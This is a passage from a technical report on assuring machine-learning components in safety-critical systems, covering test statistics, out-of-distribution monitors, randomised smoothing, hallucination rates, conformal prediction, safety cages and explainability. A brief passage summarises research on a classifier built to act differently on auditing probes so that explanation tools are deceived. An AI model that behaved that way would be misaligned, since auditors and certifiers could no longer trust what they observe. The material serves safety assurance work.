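The formula assumes independent encounters. If 30,000 encounters come from 300 drives with 100 encounters each, those within a drive share the same weather, camera and route. Even a correlation of 0.1 within each drive makes them equivalent to only about 2,750 independent encounters (30,000 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1), which would support a limit of about 1 miss in 900.

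The encounters also have to come from real use, in realistic proportions. Testers can stage 30,000 encounters on a track far faster than they would occur on the campus, but those tests would measure the miss rate on the track. Staged tests are better suited to rare conditions, with separate results for each. For example, about 300 encounters in heavy rain without a miss would show that the miss rate in those conditions is below 1%.

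Test results also stay valid only if the component stays the same. Retraining, a new camera or a move to smaller hardware can each change its errors, so the old results may no longer apply. A company that updates its model every month can't run a 20-month test on each version.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that whatever decides whether each test passed must itself be correct. They also warn about effects that build up over time, such as memory that slowly fills. A thousand one-hour tests that each begin with a restart would never reveal such a fault.

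A requirement that takes account of these problems could read:

> The component shall miss the obstacle in no more than 3 of at least 77,500 independent encounters, sampled in proportion to how often each operating condition occurs in use. The developer shall also test it in at least 300 encounters in each condition listed in the hazard analysis, and it shall detect every obstacle in these tests. The developer shall set the sampling method and these numbers before testing, and repeat the tests after any change that could affect the component's outputs.

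### TÜV Austria's audit approach

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has built an audit around this kind of statistical test. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the catalogue, which the company has developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. It also covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy, but its core has three parts:

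1. The developer defines the application domain: the conditions of use, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure for drawing independent samples.
2. The developer sets minimum performance requirements, based on the risks.
3. A statistical test on new samples from the domain shows whether the component meets them.

The sampling procedure is the most useful addition to an ordinary list of operating conditions, because a performance figure means little without it. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that checks painted metal parts for scratches. If 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red, a system that is right on every blue part and wrong on every red one scores 80% on a random sample, but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

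Another of their examples shows why test size matters. A classifier must be right more than 90% of the time. If it gets 94 of 100 cases right, it fails the test, because a classifier at exactly 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. With 188 of 200 right, the observed accuracy is the same, but that probability falls to 3% and the classifier passes.

Schweighofer and colleagues also warn about running many tests on the same data. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, have a 40% chance of at least one false pass. They recommend a stricter threshold for each test, such as 0.5% when there are ten. For the shuttle's limit, this would raise the number of encounters in the zero-miss test from 30,000 to about 53,000. The correction is necessary if a developer submits ten models and keeps whichever passes. It is less clearly necessary when one component must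 pass tests for ten requirements, because a component that violates any requirement already has at most a 5% chance of passing that requirement's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

Auditors often found test sets that were too small to support any confident conclusion, and models that were intended for all of Europe but trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some developers had used image filters to imitate operating conditions instead of collecting real pictures.

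The approach still depends partly on judgement. People can interpret the written domain definition differently, so the auditors ask how an average informed user would understand it. The scheme is also not accredited, and passing it doesn't replace the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. For safety engineers, the larger limitation is the number of test cases required. Confirming 90% accuracy takes 200 cases, but the same method requires tens of thousands for the shuttle and billions for the strictest aviation targets.

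### Why testing can't justify very high confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing will close this gap for a component that nobody understands. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of another *n* hours without failure at only about 50–50. This follows, for example, from treating every failure probability as equally likely at the start, which gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). Even 50–50 odds of a billion hours without failure would take about 115,000 years of testing.

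Conventional aircraft software meets such targets because development assurance adds to the evidence from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if this assurance makes people 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure are enough to expect about 10*n* more. A manufacturer then needs only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing to cover the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience in service can support each later period.

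Most of that confidence comes from the prior work. A system that is 95% likely to have no faults is at least 95% likely never to fail because of one. Establishing that likelihood is the main obstacle for machine learning. Nobody can inspect millions of parameters and conclude that a pedestrian detector is probably fault-free, and developers have usually measured an error rate that shows it isn't.

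Aviation's record supports the value of understanding a design. Bloomfield and Rushby state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Better testing of a learned component wouldn't fix mistakes in its requirements either.

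The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is still unclear how often a learned component needs such high confidence and whether anything other than human understanding can supply the missing evidence.

### Accepting a lower integrity level

One reply is to use learned components only where testing can demonstrate the tolerable failure rate. If a component's failure led directly to a major failure condition, the limit of 1 in 100,000 flight hours would take about 300,000 hours to demonstrate, or 3,000 hours on each of 100 aircraft. The limit for a hazardous condition would take 30 million hours. The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 caps the assurance level of learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably accept this reply, since they associate the lower software levels, C and D, with failure rates that need only weak or modest assurance.

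It also narrows their disagreement with Durand and colleagues, who defended black-box testing for a runway detector that is allowed to miss 1 approach in 10,000, a limit that can be tested. However, a cap excludes learned components from the most critical functions, even where they might outperform the alternatives. It can also tempt a company to understate a hazard so that its component qualifies.

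### Adding independent safeguards

A second safeguard can make the learned component's target much easier to meet, as the laser scanner does for the shuttle. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach, provided the safeguard is simple enough for conventional assurance. It suits a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, because ordinary navigation equipment can detect when the drone strays and take over.

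Relying on a safeguard is harder when it has to recognise what is around it. Bloomfield and Rushby regard conventional emergency braking as a possible backup for a self-driving car, but it reacts late and doesn't address every hazard. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A backup with its own learned perception could do more, but it would also need assurance.

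Independence is also difficult to test. To show that the shuttle's scanner fails in no more than 1 encounter in 100, testers need about 300 encounters without a failure. But the hazard calculation depends on how often the scanner fails when the detector has already missed. If the detector misses 1 encounter in 10,000, collecting 300 such misses in normal use would take about 3 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly against a joint limit of 1 in a million would take. Redundancy therefore saves testing only if engineers have another reason to believe the two devices fail independently, such as that they work on different physical principles. Engineers can support that belief by staging encounters in fog, glare and other conditions that defeat the detector, and measuring how often the scanner fails there.

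### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, including those no one tested. Where it works, it gives engineers the kind of evidence they get from reading conventional code. VerticalCAS is a promising candidate because it has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Engineers can write a property such as "when the other aircraft is slightly above and ten seconds away, the component shall never advise a climb" and try to prove it for the whole range.

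A camera-based detector is much harder to verify. In a June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby noted that robustness proofs had scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to a self-driving car's object detector. Faster methods would solve only part of the problem, because a robustness proof can show that small changes to a picture won't change the detector's answer, but that answer may be wrong to begin with. A proof that a detector finds every pedestrian would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

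## Handling unfamiliar inputs, hostile inputs and confident errors

Testing can establish a detector's miss rate only for inputs like those in the test. In service, the detector may meet an object that no tester thought of, or someone may alter what the camera sees to defeat it. The detector will also sometimes misread an ordinary scene while reporting high confidence. Williams addresses these problems under out-of-distribution detection (AI-6), adversarial robustness (AI-7) and hallucination prevention (AI-5). Developers can reduce all three problems but can't eliminate them, so the system also needs a safe response for when the component fails.

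### Outside the domain or unlike the training data

The campus shuttle leaves its operational design domain if it drives into dense fog. Out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data, can occur even well inside that domain. For example, the shuttle may well encounter a person in a carnival costume on a clear day, and its detector may never have been trained on anything similar.

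Training data can also include inputs from outside the domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that only about 64% of the 12,212 simulated runway pictures in a public set showed an approach within the specified limits. If a model were trained on all of them, its familiar inputs would include approaches on which it should not be used.

Engineers need different monitors for the two problems. A domain monitor compares measurements, such as visibility or the aircraft's position, with written limits, so engineers can verify it like conventional software. Nobody can write such limits for unfamiliar images, so developers usually derive the monitor for those statistically from the training data. A model can also fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones, so the same paper adds monitors for inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those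 the model gets wrong. These monitors check the model's internal values or outputs for signs of error.

The researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors rejected about 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Random rejection at the same rate would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The network was wrong on nearly 18% of the images they let through. The monitor of internal values did best. The network was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with about 22% for each of the other two, which is barely above the overall error rate.

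The system still needs a domain monitor, because there is no evidence of how well the component works outside the domain. But unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of error in this test, so checking for it can't replace a limit on the errors themselves. The familiarity monitor used only simple properties such as brightness and saturation, and it rejected every moderately blurred image, although the network was still right on 58% of them.

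### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. If only 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, about 1 alarm in 500 is true.

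The shuttle's camera takes ten pictures a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds, but the shuttle is allowed only one needless hard stop in 1,000 hours. Waiting for several alarms in a row before braking helps only partly, because mistakes tend to repeat from one picture to the next.

### What recent benchmarks show

Real detectors often catch far fewer than 95% of unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that carried an ImageNet label by mistake and belonged to none of the categories, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tested eight image classifiers with 21 detection methods, setting each threshold to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The best combination missed 64.4% of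 the unfamiliar photographs. At that rate, if 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, about 7% of alarms would be for unfamiliar inputs.

Models trained on images together with text did better when given a long list of things outside the 1,000 categories, but the best still missed about 51% of unfamiliar objects. When the list contained the correct names of those objects, the best model missed only 6%. Developers can't give a deployed system such a list, because they would have to know in advance everything it will encounter.

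These photographs are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for something familiar. On 14 older datasets, one of the same classifiers, paired with the best method for each dataset, missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of the unfamiliar images. A supplier could therefore report a much lower or higher miss rate by choosing what counts as unfamiliar.

Suppliers can also choose a measure that makes their detector look good. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial images, states that a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still produce many false positives at the thresholds that safety requires. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem for controllers that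 learn by trial and error. It also measures how long a detector takes to react, which matters as much as accuracy in a moving vehicle.

A requirement for the shuttle could therefore specify the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and the delay together. The numbers in this and the later requirements are invented.

> Within the operational design domain, the monitor shall raise no more than one false alarm per 100 hours. In at least 300 staged encounters with unfamiliar objects, it shall raise an alarm within 0.5 seconds of the object coming into view at least 90% of the time. An independent team shall choose at least 100 different objects, including some that resemble objects in the training data. The developers shall not see the chosen objects before the test.

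A tester can support the false-alarm limit with about 300 hours of ordinary driving without an alarm. The 90% figure is weaker evidence because it describes only the objects chosen for the test, and nobody can draw a random sample of everything the shuttle has never encountered. Engineers should therefore not use 90% in the hazard calculation as the probability of detecting the next unfamiliar object.

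### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

An adversarial input may contain a change too small for a person to notice, or a visible pattern that looks harmless. Engineers distinguish safety hazards, which include natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which someone exploits a weakness to cause harm (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*).

A miss rate describes how often a detector fails on inputs that occur by chance. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 such encounters may still miss every encounter that an attacker arranges, if the attacker has found an alteration that works and can repeat it.

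Developers can train a model on altered examples and test it against known attacks. This helps, but the tests show only that those attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that researchers later broke many defences that had seemed to work. It offers a mathematical guarantee against every change to an input below a certain size, including untested ones.

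### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing wraps an existing classifier in a simple procedure:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

A small change to the original image only slightly shifts the range of noisy copies that the procedure is likely to produce. If one answer has a large lead, the shift can't overturn it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius *R*:

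> R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1.

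Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 97.7% of noisy copies "pedestrian" and the rest "background". Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2, so *R* is about 0.25 × 4, or 1.0.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for a neural network, a set of decision trees or a supplier's sealed product, as long as a tester can submit inputs and read the outputs. This makes its guarantee one of the few strong ones that suit an algorithm-agnostic requirement.

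### How little the guarantee covers

A radius of 1.0 allows only small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of this size could turn one pixel from black to white, alter 100 pixels by 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. A sticker that fills 50 by 50 pixels would stay within the radius only if it differed from what it covers by no more than about 5 steps per pixel, which would make it nearly invisible. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an ordinary printed pattern.

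Smoothing also costs accuracy, because noise hides real detail as well as an attacker's changes. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Radius | Images classified correctly with a guarantee | Accuracy of the same classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The method is also slow. Testers can't know p_A exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from the noisy copies. If all 100 copies give the same answer, testers can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies agree, the maximum radius rises to about 3.8σ. Processing 100,000 copies of one ImageNet picture takes about 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), but the shuttle has only a tenth of a second per picture.

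Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the noisy runs in one step, then subtract a safety margin measured on separate calibration data. This came within 0.84 percentage points of the slow method's guaranteed accuracy. The margin is valid only for inputs from the same source as the calibration data, and an attacker's inputs may come from elsewhere. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the runs with an approximate calculation and reports speeds up to 494 times higher on small devices. The calculation needs access to the network's inner layers, so the method no longer treats the classifier as a black box.

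Lin and colleagues also note that ordinary classifiers perform badly on very noisy images. Developers usually have to retrain them on such images to get a useful radius. A company can apply the original method to a supplier's sealed model, but because it cannot retrain the model, it may get almost no guarantee.

A requirement for hostile inputs should cover both small changes and physical attacks:

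> For at least 60% of 1,000 independent test images, the component shall give the correct answer, and the developer shall show that no change to the image with a radius below 0.5 alters that answer. An independent security team with 20 working days and full access to the component shall find no printed pattern, up to 30 cm across, that stops the shuttle from braking for a test dummy.

Randomised smoothing takes 110 seconds per image, which is acceptable when testers check the first part offline. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed version of the component, so testers need another method of proof if the deployed version does not use smoothing. The second part is closer to a real attack, but passing it shows only that one team found nothing in 20 days. The laser scanner is the better protection here, since a pattern that causes errors in camera recognition should not hide a solid object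 from a laser.

### Output that the input does not support

A limit on hallucination needs a definition of hallucination that testers can apply. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* defines it as any content in a nursing note that the reference transcript of the same case does not support. The researchers split each note into single claims and checked each one against the transcript. The same definition works for other components if the component's input takes the place of the transcript.

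Under this definition, a hallucination is a claim that the source doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true. If a patient misremembers a dose and the note repeats it, the note is wrong but the model has not hallucinated. The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the claims. This is inexpensive, but GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so a safety case would need people to recheck a sample.

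Measured hallucination rates can be high. In 2026, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a system that looks for problems in prescriptions. Working alone, the model hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions, or 19.7%. Nineteen of these errors were wrong advice about doses, 16 were invented drug interactions and 7 were false statements about what a drug is for. When the model was given information from the drugs' package inserts, it hallucinated on 10, or 4.7%.

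This is an improvement, but the 95% Wilson interval for the lower figure runs from about 2.6% to 8.4%. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Doctors most need help with interactions when patients take many drugs, so the average understates the problem.

Hallucination rates from different tasks are hard to compare. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* found hallucinations in 74.4% of 2,520 readings of medical images by general-purpose models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in clinical notes. The rate per note would be higher than this rate per sentence. If hallucinations were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

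Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. They also found that 3.45% of sentences had omissions, more than twice the hallucination rate. A model can avoid hallucinating by writing less, so a limit on unsupported claims needs to be paired with a limit on missing facts. Some errors both omit a fact and make a false claim, as when a system in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

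A requirement for a model that summarises patient records could read:

> No more than 1% of summaries shall contain an unsupported claim that could change treatment. No more than 1% shall omit a recorded allergy or current medicine. Two clinicians shall independently check 600 randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records.

Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system meets either limit only if at most one of the 600 summaries fails it. They count summaries rather than claims because thirty claims about one patient are not independent cases. The main weakness is that the clinicians checking the summaries may overlook a false claim in fluent text. Testers can measure this by secretly adding known errors to some summaries and counting how many the clinicians find.

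### Confidence and when to decline

These checks happen before release. In use, nobody knows the right answer yet, so the system needs a sign of which outputs to distrust. The obvious sign is the model's own confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it agrees with how often the model is right. Testers usually sort outputs into groups by confidence and compute an average gap:

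> calibration error = Σ (share of outputs in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a component gives 1,000 answers. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 99% but only 96% are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 80% but 70% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.8 percentage points.

A component can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, if it reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is zero. Mohseni and colleagues warn that a deep network's output probabilities don't fully represent its uncertainty and can't guarantee that a system will predict failures.

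Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is low. NASA suggests that the system could instead return several candidate answers. In the example above, the component gives 144 wrong answers. If it declines the 400 less confident cases, 24 wrong answers remain among 600, so the error rate falls from 14.4% to 4%, but the component answers only 60% of cases. A requirement should limit both errors and refusals, because a component could meet a limit on errors alone by declining every case.

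### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any model that can score possible answers, even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated.

Developers need a set of labelled calibration examples that they did not use for training. For each example, they compute a score that is high when the model rates the correct answer as unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability it gives to that answer. They then sort the scores. With *M* examples and a permitted error rate ε, Park and colleagues give the cut-off as the score in this position, counting from the smallest:

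> ⌈(M + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and an error rate of 5%, the position is 1,000 × 0.95, so the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. For each new picture, the component returns every answer that scores 0.7 or less, which means every answer the model considers at least 30% probable. If these are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the shuttle can brake without deciding between them.

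If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the first 950, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct answer. A set of every possible answer would always include the correct one, so a requirement should also limit the size of the sets.

The 95% is an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of encounters happen by day and 10% at night. The sets could contain the right answer in 99% of daytime cases and only 59% of night-time cases, and the average would still be 95%. Developers can calibrate separately for each condition, but they then need calibration examples for each one. A strict error limit also requires many examples. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a usable cut-off only with at least 9,999.

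The guarantee also fails when conditions change. If 40% of encounters now happen at night, the same sets contain the right answer only 83% of the time (0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 59%). The method doesn't detect this change, so developers need separate monitoring. Unfamiliar and hostile inputs also break the assumption that conditions stay the same. If an object belongs to none of the categories, no set of categories can contain the right answer.

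### Putting the model in a safety cage

Any of these methods can fail, so the surrounding system has to limit the harm from a wrong output. ECSS calls this a safety cage, a set of rules that take effect before the system reaches a catastrophic state. Each rule pairs a condition to watch for with a fixed response, which can block an action, such as a command that would raise the pressure in a pipe above its limit, or force one, such as a manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

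In one of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft approaches another in orbit, and a learned component estimates the distance between them from camera images. A Kalman filter, a conventional calculation that combines measurements with a model of the motion, gives a range of plausible distances. If the component's estimate falls outside that range, the system raises an alarm. It can then fall back on its other sensors or move the spacecraft away.

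In another example, a learned component estimates a lunar lander's height to decide when to fire the engines. Firing too late causes a crash, while firing too early mostly wastes fuel. A conventional algorithm makes a less precise estimate in parallel, and the system gives this estimate more weight as the lander nears the surface. The conventional algorithm does not have to perform as well as the learned component, as long as it is good enough to prevent a crash.

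The ECSS handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because two learned components can share a weakness. However, most detectors of unfamiliar inputs are learned or statistical, and the handbook lists such a check among its own tools. A reasonable compromise is to let the detector trigger a cautious response but leave it out of the calculation that shows the system is safe, which should depend on the conventional parts.

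This also fits Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for simple, conventional safeguards. ECSS is more optimistic about machine learning and expects that better methods will eventually let learned functions work without a cage. Until then, designers have to set the cage's limits loose enough for the component to be useful and tight enough to stop a dangerous output.

### Safe states and time limits

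The shuttle's safe state is to stand still. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safe state may be continued flight under conventional control. A ventilator must keep the patient breathing. A model that summarises records can return no summary and fall back on a person, who needs enough time and information to take over.

The transition to a safe state also needs analysis. ECSS warns that a system may pass through other unsafe states on the way. For example, a shuttle that stops whenever it gets an alarm might stop on a railway crossing.

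Time often decides whether a backup is any use. Suppose the shuttle travels at 5 metres per second and the camera can first see an obstacle 15 metres away. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes 5 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or 2 seconds, for everything before the brakes act. If the monitor waits 1 second to confirm an alarm, only 1 second remains for the rest. A requirement could divide up this time:

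> The monitor shall raise an alarm within 1 second of the first unreliable output. The backup shall apply the brakes within 0.5 seconds of the alarm. The backup shall not depend on the detector's output, processor or power supply.

Testers can check whether the system brakes in time by feeding it false detector outputs at random moments and timing the response. If 300 such faults produce no late braking, they can be 95% confident that the response is late less than 1% of the time under those test conditions. The tests should include the worst conditions, such as full speed on a wet slope. They will still miss faults that the testers did not think to inject.

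Most alarms will be false, and a hard stop for each one would injure passengers. The shuttle can instead slow gently when the monitor alone raises an alarm, and brake hard only when the laser scanner also detects something in the shuttle's path. At half speed, the shuttle needs 1.25 metres to stop, and the time available before braking rises from 2 seconds to 5.5.

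## Making outputs understandable and giving people a workable role

Many systems rely on a person to catch the component's errors. A radiologist checks the scan that software has marked, and a driver takes the wheel when the automation reaches its limits. Explainability (AI-8) and human-AI teaming (AI-9), the last two areas of Williams's framework, concern what people need in these roles.

### Who needs an explanation

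EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. The level of detail and the timing have to suit the person receiving it.

The explanation people need of a component's output depends on what they have to decide and how much time they have. A developer deciding which pictures to collect may want to know why a detector misses people standing next to a certain van, and has weeks to open up the model and find out. An accident investigator has to establish what the component received, what it reported and what the operator saw, and then decide what must change before the fleet runs again. A certifier asks similar questions before there has been an accident. A pilot who receives a suggestion to divert to another airport may have a minute to accept or reject it, and has no use for the picture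 of neuron activity that might help the developer.

The right time for an explanation can also depend on the action. In EASA's example, a system that lowers the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand because the aircraft will fly differently. In an emergency, an explanation may not help the crew until afterwards. Pilots also interpret a system using what they learned about it in training, which EASA calls latent explainability.

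### Explanations that do not match the model

Most methods for explaining neural networks are post-hoc, meaning they try to explain an output after the model has produced it. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Local approximation makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that input. This method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any type of model.

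Both kinds can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't describe the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. A saliency map that reflects the model should then change completely. Maps from some methods did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same because they mostly traced image edges. A developer using that method could see a neat outline of a pedestrian from a network that can't recognise one.

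In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) attacked two widely used explanation methods that query a model with altered inputs. These inputs often look unlike real data, so they built a classifier that could recognise them. It decided real cases by race but ignored race on the altered inputs, so the explanations could point to harmless features instead. Even an honest supplier's model may behave differently on unnatural inputs than on real ones.

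EASA expects applicants to ensure that explanations for users are valid, but its 2024 guidance gives no method for showing this. One practical check is to plant a known cause and see whether people using the explanation find it.

### A requirement for each audience

The numbers in these requirements are invented. For the developer of a pedestrian detector:

> An independent team shall train 20 versions of the component, each with a different hidden fault, such as ignoring people next to one brand of van. Developers who do not know the faults shall use the explanation tool to identify at least 18 of them, taking no more than two working days for each, and shall name the data needed to correct them.

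The team can plant these faults through the training data, whatever the type of model. A second group of developers should attempt the same task without the tool, since they might find the faults just as quickly by looking through the pedestrians the model missed. Even if developers using the tool find 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is 70% to 97%, so developers may still miss many faults with a tool that passes.

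For the investigator:

> The system shall record every input to the component, every output and its confidence, everything the display showed and every action the user took. The record shall survive a crash. Within five working days of receiving the record, investigators from outside the company shall reproduce the outputs and decide which, if any, of the sensor, the component, the display and the user's procedures to change. They shall identify the correct cause in at least 27 of 30 staged incidents.

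EASA's guidance calls for much of this recording, including a crashworthy memory for airborne systems, and for recording to start automatically no later than the system itself. With a frozen model and deterministic hardware, investigators can rerun the recorded inputs and get the same outputs. They can also change the inputs. If the detector finds the person only after investigators erase the van from the picture, they have learned something about the cause of the error without examining the model's internals. A certifier can watch the same tests before approving the product.

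For the pilot:

> Within 2 seconds of each suggested diversion, the display shall show the main reasons for it, the confidence in it, and any condition outside the operational design domain. In simulator tests, pilots using this display shall reject at least 80% of wrong suggestions and accept at least 95% of right ones. They shall also reject more wrong suggestions than pilots who see only the suggestion.

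Without the limit on accepting right suggestions, an explanation that made pilots suspicious of everything would meet the requirement. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate, and this test measures whether pilots can do so. Asking them whether they liked the explanation wouldn't show that, because a fluent reason for a wrong answer can make the answer more persuasive.

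### The pilots' case against black boxes

In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA consider "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. They argue that pilots who remain responsible for the outcome need a matching degree of understanding and control, and that a system shouldn't receive lighter scrutiny because it is called "AI".

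Durand and colleagues defended the opposing view for a runway detector, arguing that measured behaviour can be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a working example from medicine, an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. This met targets agreed in advance with the US regulator, and no specialist checked the images at the point of care. The system misses about one case in eight, but everyone can know that figure before deciding to use it.

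The pilots are right to object where the tolerable failure rate is too low to verify by testing, because confidence then has to come from understanding the design. A post-hoc explanation should not change their minds in those cases. However, their position depends on manufacturers being able to make a learned component understandable with enough effort, and saliency maps don't achieve that. Read strictly, the ban would exclude every deep neural network, including a runway detector with conventional safeguards and errors that testers can count. For that detector, measured behaviour and a good recording are probably enough.

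ECA and IFALPA also want AI to give pilots options, each with a confidence level, rather than a fixed outcome. The pilot would choose and start any action, and could override any automation that uses the AI's output. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that AI have the same authority as any normal aircraft system, since an autopilot already moves the controls without offering a choice each time. Options also don't help when the pilot has no time to read them.

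### What EASA's levels ask of the person

EASA sorts applications into levels by how the person and the system divide the work. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, describes Levels 0 to 3, and EASA's 2024 guidance subdivides Levels 1 to 3.

| Level | What the system does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to a decision | Nothing in real time |
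| 1A | Presents or analyses information, e.g. highlights other aircraft | Interpret it and make every decision |
| 1B | Supports a decision, e.g. suggests a diversion | Judge the suggestion, then choose |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction, e.g. configures the aircraft for landing | Monitor it, with the ability to check every decision and stop every action |
| 2B | Makes some decisions with relative independence, e.g. a virtual co-pilot | Monitor it, share an understanding of the situation, and intervene in any action when needed |
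| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, e.g. flies one of a fleet of drones | Respond to alerts and override when safety requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Nothing, because there is no user |

An application gets the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and an applicant who is unsure should assume the higher level. EASA expects no new kind of explanation for users at Level 1A, where existing cockpit design rules are enough. It does expect one from Level 1B upwards, except at Level 3B, where only developers, certifiers and investigators still need explanations.

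The pilots' demand for options corresponds roughly to Level 1B. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's 2025 proposal, ECA warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Level 2B gives AI that kind of authority.

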